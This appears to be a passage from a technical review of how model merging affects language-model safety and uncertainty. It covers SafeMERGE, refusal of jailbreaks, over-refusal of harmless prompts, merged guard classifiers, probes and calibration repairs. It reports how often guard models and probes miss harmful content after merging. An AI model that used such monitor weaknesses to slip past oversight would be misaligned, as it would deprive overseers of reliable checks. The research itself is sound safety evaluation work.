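It isn't clear what the fall on ToxiGen means. Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of generated toxicity, but Gemma's score is 43.2 for the base and for each of the first three blends, which would be a strange coincidence if the models were writing text. The identical scores would make sense if the models had to classify each statement as hateful or not and gave the same answer every time, because the score would then be the share of statements for which that answer is right. The public test library that Hu and colleagues used has a version of ToxiGen in which models classify statements this way.

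If they used that version, the blends became worse at recognising hateful statements, but did not necessarily write more of them. Their ranking of statements by hatefulness might even be intact. A model whose logit for "yes" is always a little below its logit for "no" will never label a statement hateful, but the gap may still be smaller for hateful statements than for harmless ones. Computing AUROC from the same outputs would show how well the blends still rank the statements. The sudden change between 0.9 and 1 also resembles the jump in ECE for Gemma-3-12B, which a difference in prompts might have caused.

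Neither test measures refusals, so the results don't show how the blends respond to harmful requests.

### Merging to restore refusals

Other researchers merge models to make them safer. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes merging as a way to improve alignment with little compute, such as by removing unsafe knowledge or reversing safety damage from fine-tuning. It is uncertain how widely developers do this. The survey reports that industry often averages models fine-tuned for the same task, but the purpose is to improve performance in general. This is not evidence about safety tuning.

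Fine-tuning a safety-tuned model on harmless material, such as school mathematics, can make it comply with more harmful requests. One remedy, RESTA, subtracts a task vector that represents unsafe behaviour. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) propose a method that changes only some of the network's layers.

For each layer, SafeMERGE takes the difference between the weights of the safety-tuned model and its base as an indication of what safety training changed. It projects the layer's fine-tuning change, ΔW_f, onto this difference and computes the cosine similarity between the change and its projection. If the similarity is below a cutoff, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces the change with

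ΔW_merged = αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s,

where ΔW_s is the corresponding change in a copy of the model trained on safe replies to harmful prompts. The other layers stay as they were.

Each cell in the table gives percentage accuracy on the fine-tuning task, followed by the percentage of harmful replies on the DirectHarm test.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
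|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 55.2, 5.0 | 72.6, 12.5 | 57.1, 5.8 | 72.2, 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8, 11.3 | 78.2, 28.3 | 74.2, 11.9 | 78.5, 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | 58.4, 18.2 | 70.1, 25.3 | 60.7, 18.8 | 72.9, 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 54.6, 14.2 | 77.0, 22.1 | 56.3, 18.3 | 78.4, 10.1 |

RESTA made the models safer but undid most of what they had learned from fine-tuning. SafeMERGE kept the new skill, and in the last three rows of the table it left the model with fewer harmful replies than before fine-tuning. The choice of layers matters. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far their weights had moved rather than in which direction, Llama-3.1's accuracy in mathematics fell to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its replies were still harmful.

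A guard model, Llama Guard 3, classified which replies were harmful, and a second one, ShieldGemma, showed similar trends. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. The true shares of harmful replies may therefore be higher than those in the table, but the comparison between methods still holds if Llama Guard 3 misses a similar proportion of each model's harmful replies.

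These results measure the models' behaviour, not their confidence. The main results also omit how often the models refuse harmless requests. Without that rate, a model that recognises danger better looks the same as one that refuses more requests of every kind. Steady scores on IFEval and MMLU rule out blanket refusal, but not refusal of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### False alarms and misses in merged chat models

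Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, tested for both kinds of error. They took tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained five copies of each on human and AI preferences: one for helpfulness, one for honesty, one for harmlessness and two for combinations of these. They then merged each model's five copies using twelve methods. SaladBench measured safety on harmful prompts, and OR-Bench measured how well a model avoids refusing harmless ones. Higher scores are better on both.

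| Model | Llama, SaladBench | Llama, OR-Bench | Mistral, SaladBench | Mistral, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Harmlessness parent | 92.4 | 27.9 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Helpfulness-and-harmlessness parent | 90.3 | 58.9 | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| DELLA with TIES | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 84.3 |

DELLA is a variant of DARE in which the size of each weight change affects whether it is dropped. Combined with TIES, it made the Llama model far less likely to refuse harmless prompts, but also more likely to give unsafe replies to harmful ones. The share of unsafe replies, taken as 100 minus the SaladBench score, rose from 8.8% to 12.1%. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* averages the two tests into a single harmlessness score, which rose from 59.1 to 79.0 despite the increase in unsafe replies.

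A merge that only made the model more likely to answer, without changing how it ranks prompts, would do something like this, reducing false alarms but increasing misses. That change alone couldn't explain the Mistral result, where the same method improved both scores over the starting model, so the merged model must have become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Preference training may explain that improvement, since one of the Mistral merge's parent models had already improved on both tests before the merge.

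### Refusal without recognition

A model may refuse harmful prompts without being able to rate how harmful they are. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to rate medical prompts on four levels of harm and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. They merged the two with equal weights. The last column of the table is the refusal rate on jailbreaks minus the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

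| Model | Harm level right (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-rating parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 | 61.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 | 62.1 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 19.5 | 61.7 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 | 56.5 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 | 58.2 |

Plain averaging lowered both refusal rates by about seven points, as would be expected if the merged model ranked prompts by risk about as well as the refusing parent but needed a stronger signal before refusing. The DARE with TIES merge did worse than the refusing parent on both kinds of prompt, so it must have lost some of the parent's ability to separate them. Refusal rates show each model's behavior at only one refusal threshold, so a full comparison of the rankings would need a risk score for each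 prompt.

The merged model may still recognize harm, even though it almost never gives the correct harm level. It scored 0.6%, while guessing among four equally common levels would score 25%, which suggests that it mostly refused or wrote something other than a level. The original Gemma model, which had never learned this task, scored 0.3%. The test shows only that the merged models stopped reporting harm levels, although Choudhary and colleagues interpret the result as a collapse of safety recognition. Comparing the probabilities that a merged model gives to the four labels would show whether it can still tell the levels apart.

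They trace the imbalance to the length of the task vectors. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer. When the vectors disagreed on a weight's sign, TIES used the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time. The refusal vector was longer partly because the refusing parent was trained on about 262,000 examples and the harm-rating parent on about 9,000.

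When the refusing parent was also trained on only 9,000 examples, refusal survived merging less well. That parent refused 77.0% of jailbreaks, and averaging its weights with the harm-rating parent's lowered the rate to 58.8%. The averaged model still got only 10.5% of the harm levels right, so the amount of data doesn't explain the whole effect. Among the merged models, DARE with TIES got the most harm levels right, at 20.0%, but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The original result therefore doesn't show that refusal generally survives merging, because it comes from one small model and one pair of parents, and the refusing parent had much more training data.

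A parent model with poor safety training poses a different risk. Choudhary and colleagues cite earlier work in which merging one misaligned model with aligned ones compromised the safety of the merged model.

### Merged content classifiers

Guard models are the clearest case where a shifted score matters, because many systems compare the score with a fixed threshold. Merging guard models would also save time, since a chatbot may otherwise need to run separate checks for jailbreaks, hate speech and other problems.

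*HM3* (Hackmann, 2024) merges classifiers that have different labels. The method gives each classifier extra outputs for the other's labels and sets the weights of those outputs to zero. After the merge, it computes probabilities separately for each group of labels. A merged jailbreak and hate speech classifier ran in 44% less time than the two separate classifiers. Plain averaging raised the average F1 score from 0.768 to 0.798, and a search over 500 merges with DARE and TIES raised it to 0.829.

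The hate speech classifier also improved, from 0.619 to 0.729, when Hackmann merged it with itself by dropping some of its weight changes, so combining skills can't be the only source of the gain. One merge of three small classifiers failed badly, labelling most of the emotion test texts "anger".

F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number:

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses).

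If 100 inputs are harmful, a classifier that catches 90 of them and raises 20 false alarms has the same F1 (0.857) as one that catches 75 and raises none. Hackmann also gives accuracy for each label and tables of which labels the classifiers confused. These separate missed harmful inputs from false alarms, but they only cover the label with the highest probability. They don't show whether labels scored at 0.95 are correct as often after merging as before.

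The calibration of these signals probably doesn't survive plain averaging. Each label has trained output weights in only one parent and zeros in the other, so averaging two parents halves the output weights for every label. If the rest of the network stayed the same, every logit would halve as well, and a jailbreak score of 0.95 would become 0.82. The top label wouldn't change, so F1 wouldn't either. TIES avoids this halving because it leaves zeros out of its averages. This is an inference from how the method works, as Hackmann didn't measure calibration.

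In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) merged classifiers for single safety policies with one trained on many policies to build a guard called UniGuard. They tried up to 50 combinations of merging weights and kept the one with the best F1 on held-out data. Averaged over seven public tests, F1 was 82.0 for the single-policy classifiers, 90.5 for the multi-policy classifier and 90.8 for UniGuard. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on many policies, and merging added 0.3 points.

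O'Neill and colleagues note that false alarms make a guard too restrictive and that misses let harmful content through, but they compare models by F1, which combines both errors into one number. F1 also depends only on the guard's decisions, so selecting a merge by F1 doesn't constrain the scores behind them.

Researchers already measure error rates and calibration in unmerged guards, but those measurements are missing here for merged ones. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports both false positive and false negative rates, and most of the guards it covers lean towards calling text safe. On one set of chat prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5.0% of the harmless ones and missed 50.0% of the harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* reports calibration, with an average ECE of 0.13 for dedicated guards and 0.205 for general-purpose models. The same tests would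 work on a merged guard. If merging lowered the scores of a guard that already misses half of the harmful prompts, the guard would miss even more at the same threshold.

### Abstention and stated confidence

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusing to answer, whether because the answer could cause harm or because the model lacks knowledge. The studies of merged safety-tuned models count only refusals meant to prevent harm. There appears to be no published test of whether a merged model still abstains when it lacks knowledge.

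*Mix Data or Merge Models?* comes closest to testing this. It uses HaluEval-Wild, a test for made-up content on which higher scores are better. With plain averaging, the Llama model's score rose from 53.5 to 57.8, while the Mistral model's fell from 62.2 to 60.6. A higher score could mean that the model knows more or that it declines to answer more often, and the total doesn't distinguish the two.

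Stated confidence, such as "I'm 80% sure", also seems to be untested in merged safety-tuned models. The nearest evidence is the small EpiCaR model, whose judgement of its own mathematics fell to chance after merging, but this is weak evidence of how safety-tuned models would behave.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Many merging papers report results on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data unlike what the model was trained on. These results usually measure accuracy on tasks that none of the parent models learned. *CASS* (2026) merges models for twelve image tasks, tests the merged model on eight others, and raises accuracy on those eight from 57.0% to 58.8%. *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025) modifies task arithmetic and raises average accuracy on unfamiliar image datasets from 67.0% to 68.6%.

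A warning signal has to reveal that an input is unfamiliar. This is different from classifying the input correctly, since a model can classify strange images fairly well without becoming less confident, or classify them badly but with suitably low confidence. Testing the signal would mean computing the AUROC of confidence for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Nobody seems to have published this test for merged safety-tuned models or guards, so whether merging weakens the signal is an open question.

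### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its output. For example, developers can train a probe to recognise harmful requests and run it alongside the model. After a merge, they could keep the old probe or train a new one, but success with a new probe wouldn't show that the old one still works.

Suppose harmful requests shift a parent model's activations by 5 units in the direction (1, 0), and the probe flags requests that cause a shift above 4 in that direction. If harmful requests shift the merged model's activations by 5 units in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the old probe measures only 3 and does not flag them. A new probe aligned with the new direction could still measure the full 5.

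In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters with versions adapted to mathematics or code. They then trained new linear classifiers, or probes, on the last layer of each model to predict linguistic properties. The merged models often contained more information about word structure and sentence structure than either parent, even though their task scores were mostly between those of the parents or below both. The ranking of models by internal information agreed only weakly with the ranking by task score.

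So a merged model can keep or even gain information that its behaviour doesn't reflect. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads (the components that move information between words) that the harm-rating parent needed for its task. Every merged model still relied on about half to two thirds of those heads, but none rated more than 12.9% of prompts correctly.

Neither experiment tested a parent model's probe on a merged model, and neither used a probe for harmful requests, so whether safety probes still work after merging has not been measured. Comparing the parent's probe, at its original threshold, with a probe newly trained on the same merged model would show whether the information about harmful requests survived and whether the parent's probe could still detect it.

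## How can uncertainty be kept or restored after merging?

A merged model can have the wrong overall level of confidence, poorly rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct, or no longer show where its parents disagreed. With labelled examples, a developer can correct the overall level of confidence without adding computation when the model runs. Improving the ranking usually means running more than one network per input, or the same network more than once. Recovering the parents' disagreement requires information that the merged weights no longer contain.

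### Refitting the temperature

Temperature scaling is the repair that takes the least work, and Yoshida and colleagues recommend calibrating after the merge, not before. A developer runs the merged model on held-out labelled examples, stores the logits and searches for the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. Suppose the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, always with a logit margin of 4, and gets 80 right. Its confidence is about 98% on every answer, and dividing the logits by the best T, about 2.9, lowers that to 80%, which matches its accuracy.

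| T | Confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 2.9 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The best value is 4 / ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 2.89, which makes the model's confidence equal its accuracy. From then on, the developer divides all the model's logits by 2.89.

A model merged from several tasks may need several temperatures. Suppose merging has weakened the signal for another task, so that the model is again right 80% of the time but with a margin of only 1. Its confidence on that task is 0.73, which is too low, and the best temperature is 0.72. A single temperature fitted to equal numbers of examples from both tasks is 2.32. It lowers the model's confidence on both tasks, which helps on the first (from 0.98 to 0.85) but makes the second worse (from 0.73 to 0.61). The average gap between confidence and accuracy only falls from 12.5 points to 12.1.

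Wu and Gales raise a similar objection within a single task. A single temperature shifts the confidence of every prediction in the same direction, which can lower it for predictions that were rightly confident. They divide the predictions into regions and fit a temperature for each. In a merged model, the tasks are a natural choice of regions, as long as the system can identify which task an input belongs to.

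A correction can also use more than one feature of the output. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, recalibrated two small, unmerged Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 21.2% before recalibration. A logistic formula based on the entropy of the answer cut it to 7.3%, and one that also used the top probability and its margin over the second-highest cut it to 2.1%. They fitted these formulas on about 4,200 labelled questions and didn't try smaller sets.

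Using a separate temperature for each task can change how the model ranks answers from different tasks, but on two-answer questions it doesn't change the order within a task. It also can't recover disagreement between the parent models, because a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at every temperature, whether the parents agreed on it or disagreed.

### Using uncertainty to choose the merged weights

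Some merging methods already estimate how certain each parent's weights are. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (Matena and Raffel, 2021) describes a method for finding the one set of weights that is most plausible under all the parents' Bayesian posteriors together. A posterior here is a probability distribution over the possible weights, given the training data.

Ordinary training gives only a single point, so they approximate each posterior by a normal distribution centred on the parent's weights. If every weight has the same variance, the solution is the plain average. For a better approximation they use the Fisher information F, which measures how strongly a parent's output distribution reacts to a small change in a weight. Each merged weight is then

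θ_merged = Σ λ_i F_i θ_i / Σ λ_i F_i,

where λ_i is the importance given to parent i. If a weight is 1 in a parent with F = 9 and 3 in a parent with F = 1, and both parents are equally important, the merged weight is 1.2 instead of 2.

Matena and Raffel merged five fine-tuned copies of BERT on each of three text classification tasks. Fisher weighting was more accurate than plain averaging on all three, and about as accurate as averaging the five models' probabilities, which takes five times as much compute to run. Computing the Fisher information on a set of examples takes roughly as much work as training on them once. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids this step by reusing the squared gradients that the optimizer stores during training, with similar accuracy.

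A parent's confidence affects its Fisher information, and so could change its influence on the merge. With two possible answers, F is the average of p(1−p) times the squared rate at which the margin changes with the weight. The factor p(1−p) falls from 0.09 at a confidence of 0.9 to about 0.01 at 0.99, so an overconfident parent could lose most of its influence unless its margins also react more strongly to the weights. This follows from the formula, and the accuracy results don't show how it affects the merged model's calibration.

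Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, apply the same idea to task vectors. They ask how far task arithmetic lands from a target model trained on all the data at once. They trace the error to a mismatch between the fine-tuned models and the target, because the gradient of each task's loss differs between that task's own model and the target. Their correction is

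θ_merged = θ_pre + Σ α_t H̄⁻¹ (H₀ + H_t)(θ_t − θ_pre), with H̄ = H₀ + Σ α_t H_t.

Here α_t is the scale for task t, H_t is the curvature of that task's loss (in practice, the Fisher information), and H₀ describes how firmly fine-tuning held each weight near its pretrained value. Setting every H_t to zero and H₀ to the identity matrix gives task arithmetic.

With the correction, merging a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews with four models for other sentiment datasets gave an average accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 91.8% for task arithmetic at full strength and 95.0% for a model trained on all the data. Task arithmetic reached 94.4% when its scale was tuned on the test data, so the correction's main benefit is that it needs no tuning.

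Daheim and colleagues prove that their merged model is the peak of an approximate posterior. The covariance of that posterior is the inverse of H̄, so one could sample networks from it, but their experiments use only the peak. How well sampling worked would depend on the normal approximation, and *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space* (2026) reports that this approximation poorly fits the actual differences between individual and merged updates. A poor fit would probably matter more for sampling than for using the peak, because sampling relies on the whole shape of the distribution.

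### SWAG

SWAG, short for "SWA-Gaussian", keeps the spread and uses it to make predictions. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, begin with stochastic weight averaging (SWA) over the late checkpoints of a training run. They also record how the checkpoints vary around that average, and then draw new networks from the formula

θ̃ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K−1))) D z₂.

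Σ holds a separate variance for each weight. Each of the K columns of D is the difference between one of the last K checkpoints and the running average. z₁ and z₂ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The Σ term moves each weight independently, while the D term makes weights that rose and fell together during training move together in the sampled networks.

To classify an image, Maddox and colleagues drew 30 networks and averaged their probabilities. This restores the lower confidence an ensemble has when its members disagree, and a user can also examine the disagreement itself.

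On CIFAR-100, SWAG had an NLL of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three separately trained networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. SWAG took a fifth as much training as the five-member ensemble, but it ran six times as many networks per image. Combining three SWAG models lowered the NLL to 0.618.

On ordinary test images, SWA with a fitted temperature often came close to SWAG while running one network instead of 30. SWAG's advantage was clearer when Maddox and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, which has similar classes but different-looking images. SWAG remained much better calibrated there, whereas temperature scaling was no longer effective.

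SWAG describes only the region that one training run explored, and Maddox and colleagues expect it to understate the variance in most other directions. A developer could apply the formula to a soup's parents instead of checkpoints, but the D term would take about as much storage as the parents, so keeping the parents would be simpler.

### Sampling low-rank adapters

The storage problem is much smaller with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights W₀ and learns a change BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W₀. In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) applied SWAG to the LoRA adapters of Llama 2 7B.

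The experiments used four sets of multiple-choice questions for training and testing, and included further tests on questions unlike the training data. The table shows results averaged over the question sets. The ordinary ECE column leaves out one set, ARC-Challenge, because the single adapter's ECE on it varied too much between runs to be useful.

| Method | Networks run per question | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE (%) | ECE on unfamiliar questions (%) |
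|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 1 | 72.6 | 0.80 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 5 | 72.5 | 0.77 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| SWA | 1 | 76.1 | 1.21 | 14.4 | 29.0 |
| Ensemble of five SWA models | 5 | 78.3 | 0.89 | 8.4 | 18.2 |
| SWAG | 15 | 75.5 | 0.78 | 7.4 | 15.9 |
| MultiSWAG (five SWAG models) | 15 | 78.1 | 0.63 | 5.3 | 10.3 |

SWA made the model more accurate but nearly doubled its ECE, whereas moving averages improved the calibration of image classifiers. The extra training, rather than the averaging, may have made the model more confident, since Onal and colleagues used a constant learning rate while collecting the SWA checkpoints. Sampling around the average brought ECE back to roughly the single adapter's level. Only MultiSWAG lowered ECE clearly below that level, and *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) notes that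 it needs a separate SWAG run for each of its components.

Even MultiSWAG had about the same ECE as the single adapter on unfamiliar questions, although it answered more of them correctly. The plain ensemble of five adapters barely changed calibration, but it was the best method for telling unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. ECE alone is therefore not enough for choosing a method to detect unfamiliar inputs.

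*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) describes two other ways to obtain the distribution over adapter weights. Laplace-LoRA estimates it after training from the curvature of the loss, while BloB learns it during fine-tuning. BloB is well calibrated but needs a special optimizer and about 1.5 times as many adapter parameters. On the three question sets where Onal and colleagues could compare them, Laplace-LoRA and MultiSWAG had similar NLLs.

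### Sampling around a multi-task merge

All of those networks came from training on one task at a time. Li and colleagues sampled around a merge of different tasks. Their method, ReForge, starts from an existing merged model and adjusts each weight matrix so that it handles typical inputs more like the task-specific parents do. It treats this adjustment as a regression problem, which gives both a best set of weights and a covariance for each row of the matrix:

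Σ = (1/β)(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

X contains the matrix's inputs on unlabelled examples, β is the assumed precision of the regression, λ sets how closely the result stays to the original merge, and I is the identity matrix. The covariance is small in directions that are common among the inputs and larger in rare ones.

Li and colleagues drew ten networks from this distribution and averaged their probabilities. For merges of eight and twenty image tasks, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and ECE than averaging ten copies with plain random noise added to their weights. Both approaches run ten networks, so the advantage must come from where the variation is placed. However, they traced the trade-off by trying many sampling settings on the test images, so a developer who has to fix the settings in advance might do less well.

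The covariance formula doesn't include the parents' outputs, so for a given β, Σ is the same whether the parents agree or disagree on an input. The spread among the sampled networks should therefore show that an input is unlike the examples used for the adjustment, but it won't directly show that the parents disagree.

### Keeping some of the parents

The surest way to keep the parent models' disagreement is to keep a few of the parents and run them when needed. If a system runs three parents on the 20% of inputs where the merged model is least confident, it runs 1.6 networks per input on average, including the merged model. But it never runs the parents on inputs where the merged model is confident and wrong. Running them on a small random share of the other inputs would at least show how often such mistakes occur.

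In Khan and T's experiments, sending more questions to a second model was a better use of computation than choosing the questions more carefully. Their small Qwen3 model answered 49.5% of questions correctly. When a larger model took over the 20% on which the small model was least confident, as measured by entropy, accuracy rose to 53.9%, but handing over a random 20% already gave 53.0%. A better warning signal, which required an extra run of the small model, raised accuracy to 56.7%. With the same total computation, the system could skip that signal and send 51% of the questions to the larger model by entropy alone, which gave 61.3%.

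The choice of parents also matters. *Mediator* (2025), which merges language models and routes inputs by uncertainty, points out that earlier work on averaging over Bayesian networks assumed models trained on the same data. A parent trained on traffic signs may disagree with one trained on satellite images simply because it never learned the other task. For a multi-task merge, keeping two or three models fine-tuned for each task where errors have serious consequences would be more useful.

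Keeping the parent models as LoRA adapters takes little storage, but each adapter still needs its own run through the network. Eisenstein and colleagues' results with reward models suggest that adding a separately pretrained model may help an ensemble more than adding another parent.

### Distilling the spread into one network

Distillation can train one network to reproduce an ensemble's average probabilities, but the average doesn't show whether the members disagreed. To keep that information, the network must also output a spread, as some reward models do for each score.

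For a classifier, the student can output an average probability p for each answer and a single concentration s for the whole prediction. These define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Under it, the variance of an answer's probability is

p(1−p) / (s + 1).

Suppose two parents give "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Their average is 0.5 and their variance is 0.24, which corresponds to s ≈ 0.04. If the parents instead give 0.55 and 0.45, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.0025 and s is 99. A student that learned both cases would give the same average probability, 0.5, for both questions but very different values of s, and it would need only a single run for each question.

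The merged model would be a natural starting point for the student, since it already contains much of what the parents learned. Training requires the parents' outputs on unlabelled inputs, including some on which the parents disagree. If the parents all give nearly the same confident answers on the distillation data, the student can match them by outputting a large s for every input.

Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest case because the parent models can disagree by extrapolating differently, while the student has to predict that disagreement with a single extrapolation. A developer would need to measure how much of the disagreement the student reproduces on inputs that differ from the distillation data.

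### Comparing perturbed copies of one model

A developer who has deleted the parent models can still create disagreement by slightly changing the merged weights and running the model again. Khan and T tested a low-compute version of this using quantization, which rounds weights so they can be stored in fewer bits. They had an 8-bit copy of a model answer each question, and ran a second copy with fewer bits on the same prompt. The less probability the second copy gave to the first copy's answer, the less they trusted that answer.

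They used 8,398 multiple-choice questions and unmerged Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They used half of the questions to choose the best copy, which had 6 bits, and the other half to measure how well each signal separated wrong answers from right ones. For comparison, they ran the 8-bit copy a second time with the answer options in a different order. The cost column shows extra memory traffic, where 1 equals the traffic of one run of the 8-bit copy.

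| Signal | Extra cost | AUROC, 0.6B | AUROC, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence measures and 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Reordered options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Confidence measures and reordered options | 1.00 | 0.742 | 0.815 |

The signal from the 6-bit copy mostly duplicated entropy; in the 0.6B model, the rank correlation between them was 0.83. Reordering the question's options gave a signal that had a correlation of only 0.47 with entropy, and it improved error detection much more than changing the weights did.

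Larger changes to the weights gave worse results. Four 4-bit copies of the smaller model required 2.17 units. Their disagreement, measured as in the entropy formula for ensembles, was no better than chance at finding errors. The 3-bit copy was close to guessing and disagreed most with confident answers. Random noise as large as the 4-bit rounding error worked about as well as the rounding, so quantization has no special advantage.

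The Taylor expansion shows why noisy copies like these can't replace the parents. Adding small random noise with variance σ² to every weight gives a logit a variance of about σ²‖∇f‖², where ∇f is the logit's gradient, so this variance measures sensitivity to weight changes in general. The parents' logits have a variance of about (1/k) Σ (∇f · δ_i)², where δ_i is the step from the average to parent i. An answer can be sensitive to random changes even when all the parents agree on it. The steps δ_i also can't be recovered from the merged weights alone.

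### A test to run before deleting the parents

The test compares the merged model with the best parent for each task and with an ensemble that averages the parents' probabilities. For a multi-task merge, the ensemble should instead consist of several models fine-tuned for the task being tested. All systems need the same prompts and ECE bins. The test uses half of the labelled data to fit a separate temperature for each system, including the ensemble, and the other half to measure results with and without temperature scaling.

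| Measurement | Result that favours keeping the parents |
|---|---|
| ECE and NLL for each task | After its temperature is fitted, the merged model still has a clearly worse NLL than the best parent |
| AUROC and risk–coverage curve for each task | At the same share of accepted answers, the merged model makes more errors |
| The same measures on shifted data, with the temperatures unchanged | The merged model stays confident where its accuracy falls, while the ensemble becomes less confident |
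| Rank correlation between confidence and the parents' disagreement | The merged model's confidence follows the disagreement less closely than the ensemble's or the best parent's does |

Small samples can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. With 1,000 examples in ten equal bins and an accuracy near 90% in each, a perfectly calibrated model would still show an ECE of about 2.4% by chance. Random variation in training adds more noise, as it did for the two Laya models that differed only in their seed. Repeating the merge with parents trained from other seeds would show which differences are stable.

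The shifted data should include inputs that none of the parent models can handle. Maddox and colleagues created such inputs by training on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and testing on all ten. For uncertainty to be a useful warning in this test, predictions should have high entropy on the five classes missing from training and low entropy on the other five.

A developer can measure the correlation with disagreement without labels, so the sample of real inputs can be large. A low value could mean that the merged model has lost a useful warning or that the parents' disagreement was noise, and labelled data can separate these cases. Following Khan and T's approach, the developer uses half of the labelled data to fit one formula that predicts the merged model's errors from its confidence and another that also uses the parents' disagreement, then compares their AUROC on the other half. If adding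 the disagreement improves error detection by more than the variation from resampling the questions, deleting the parents would remove a warning that the merged model's confidence doesn't provide.
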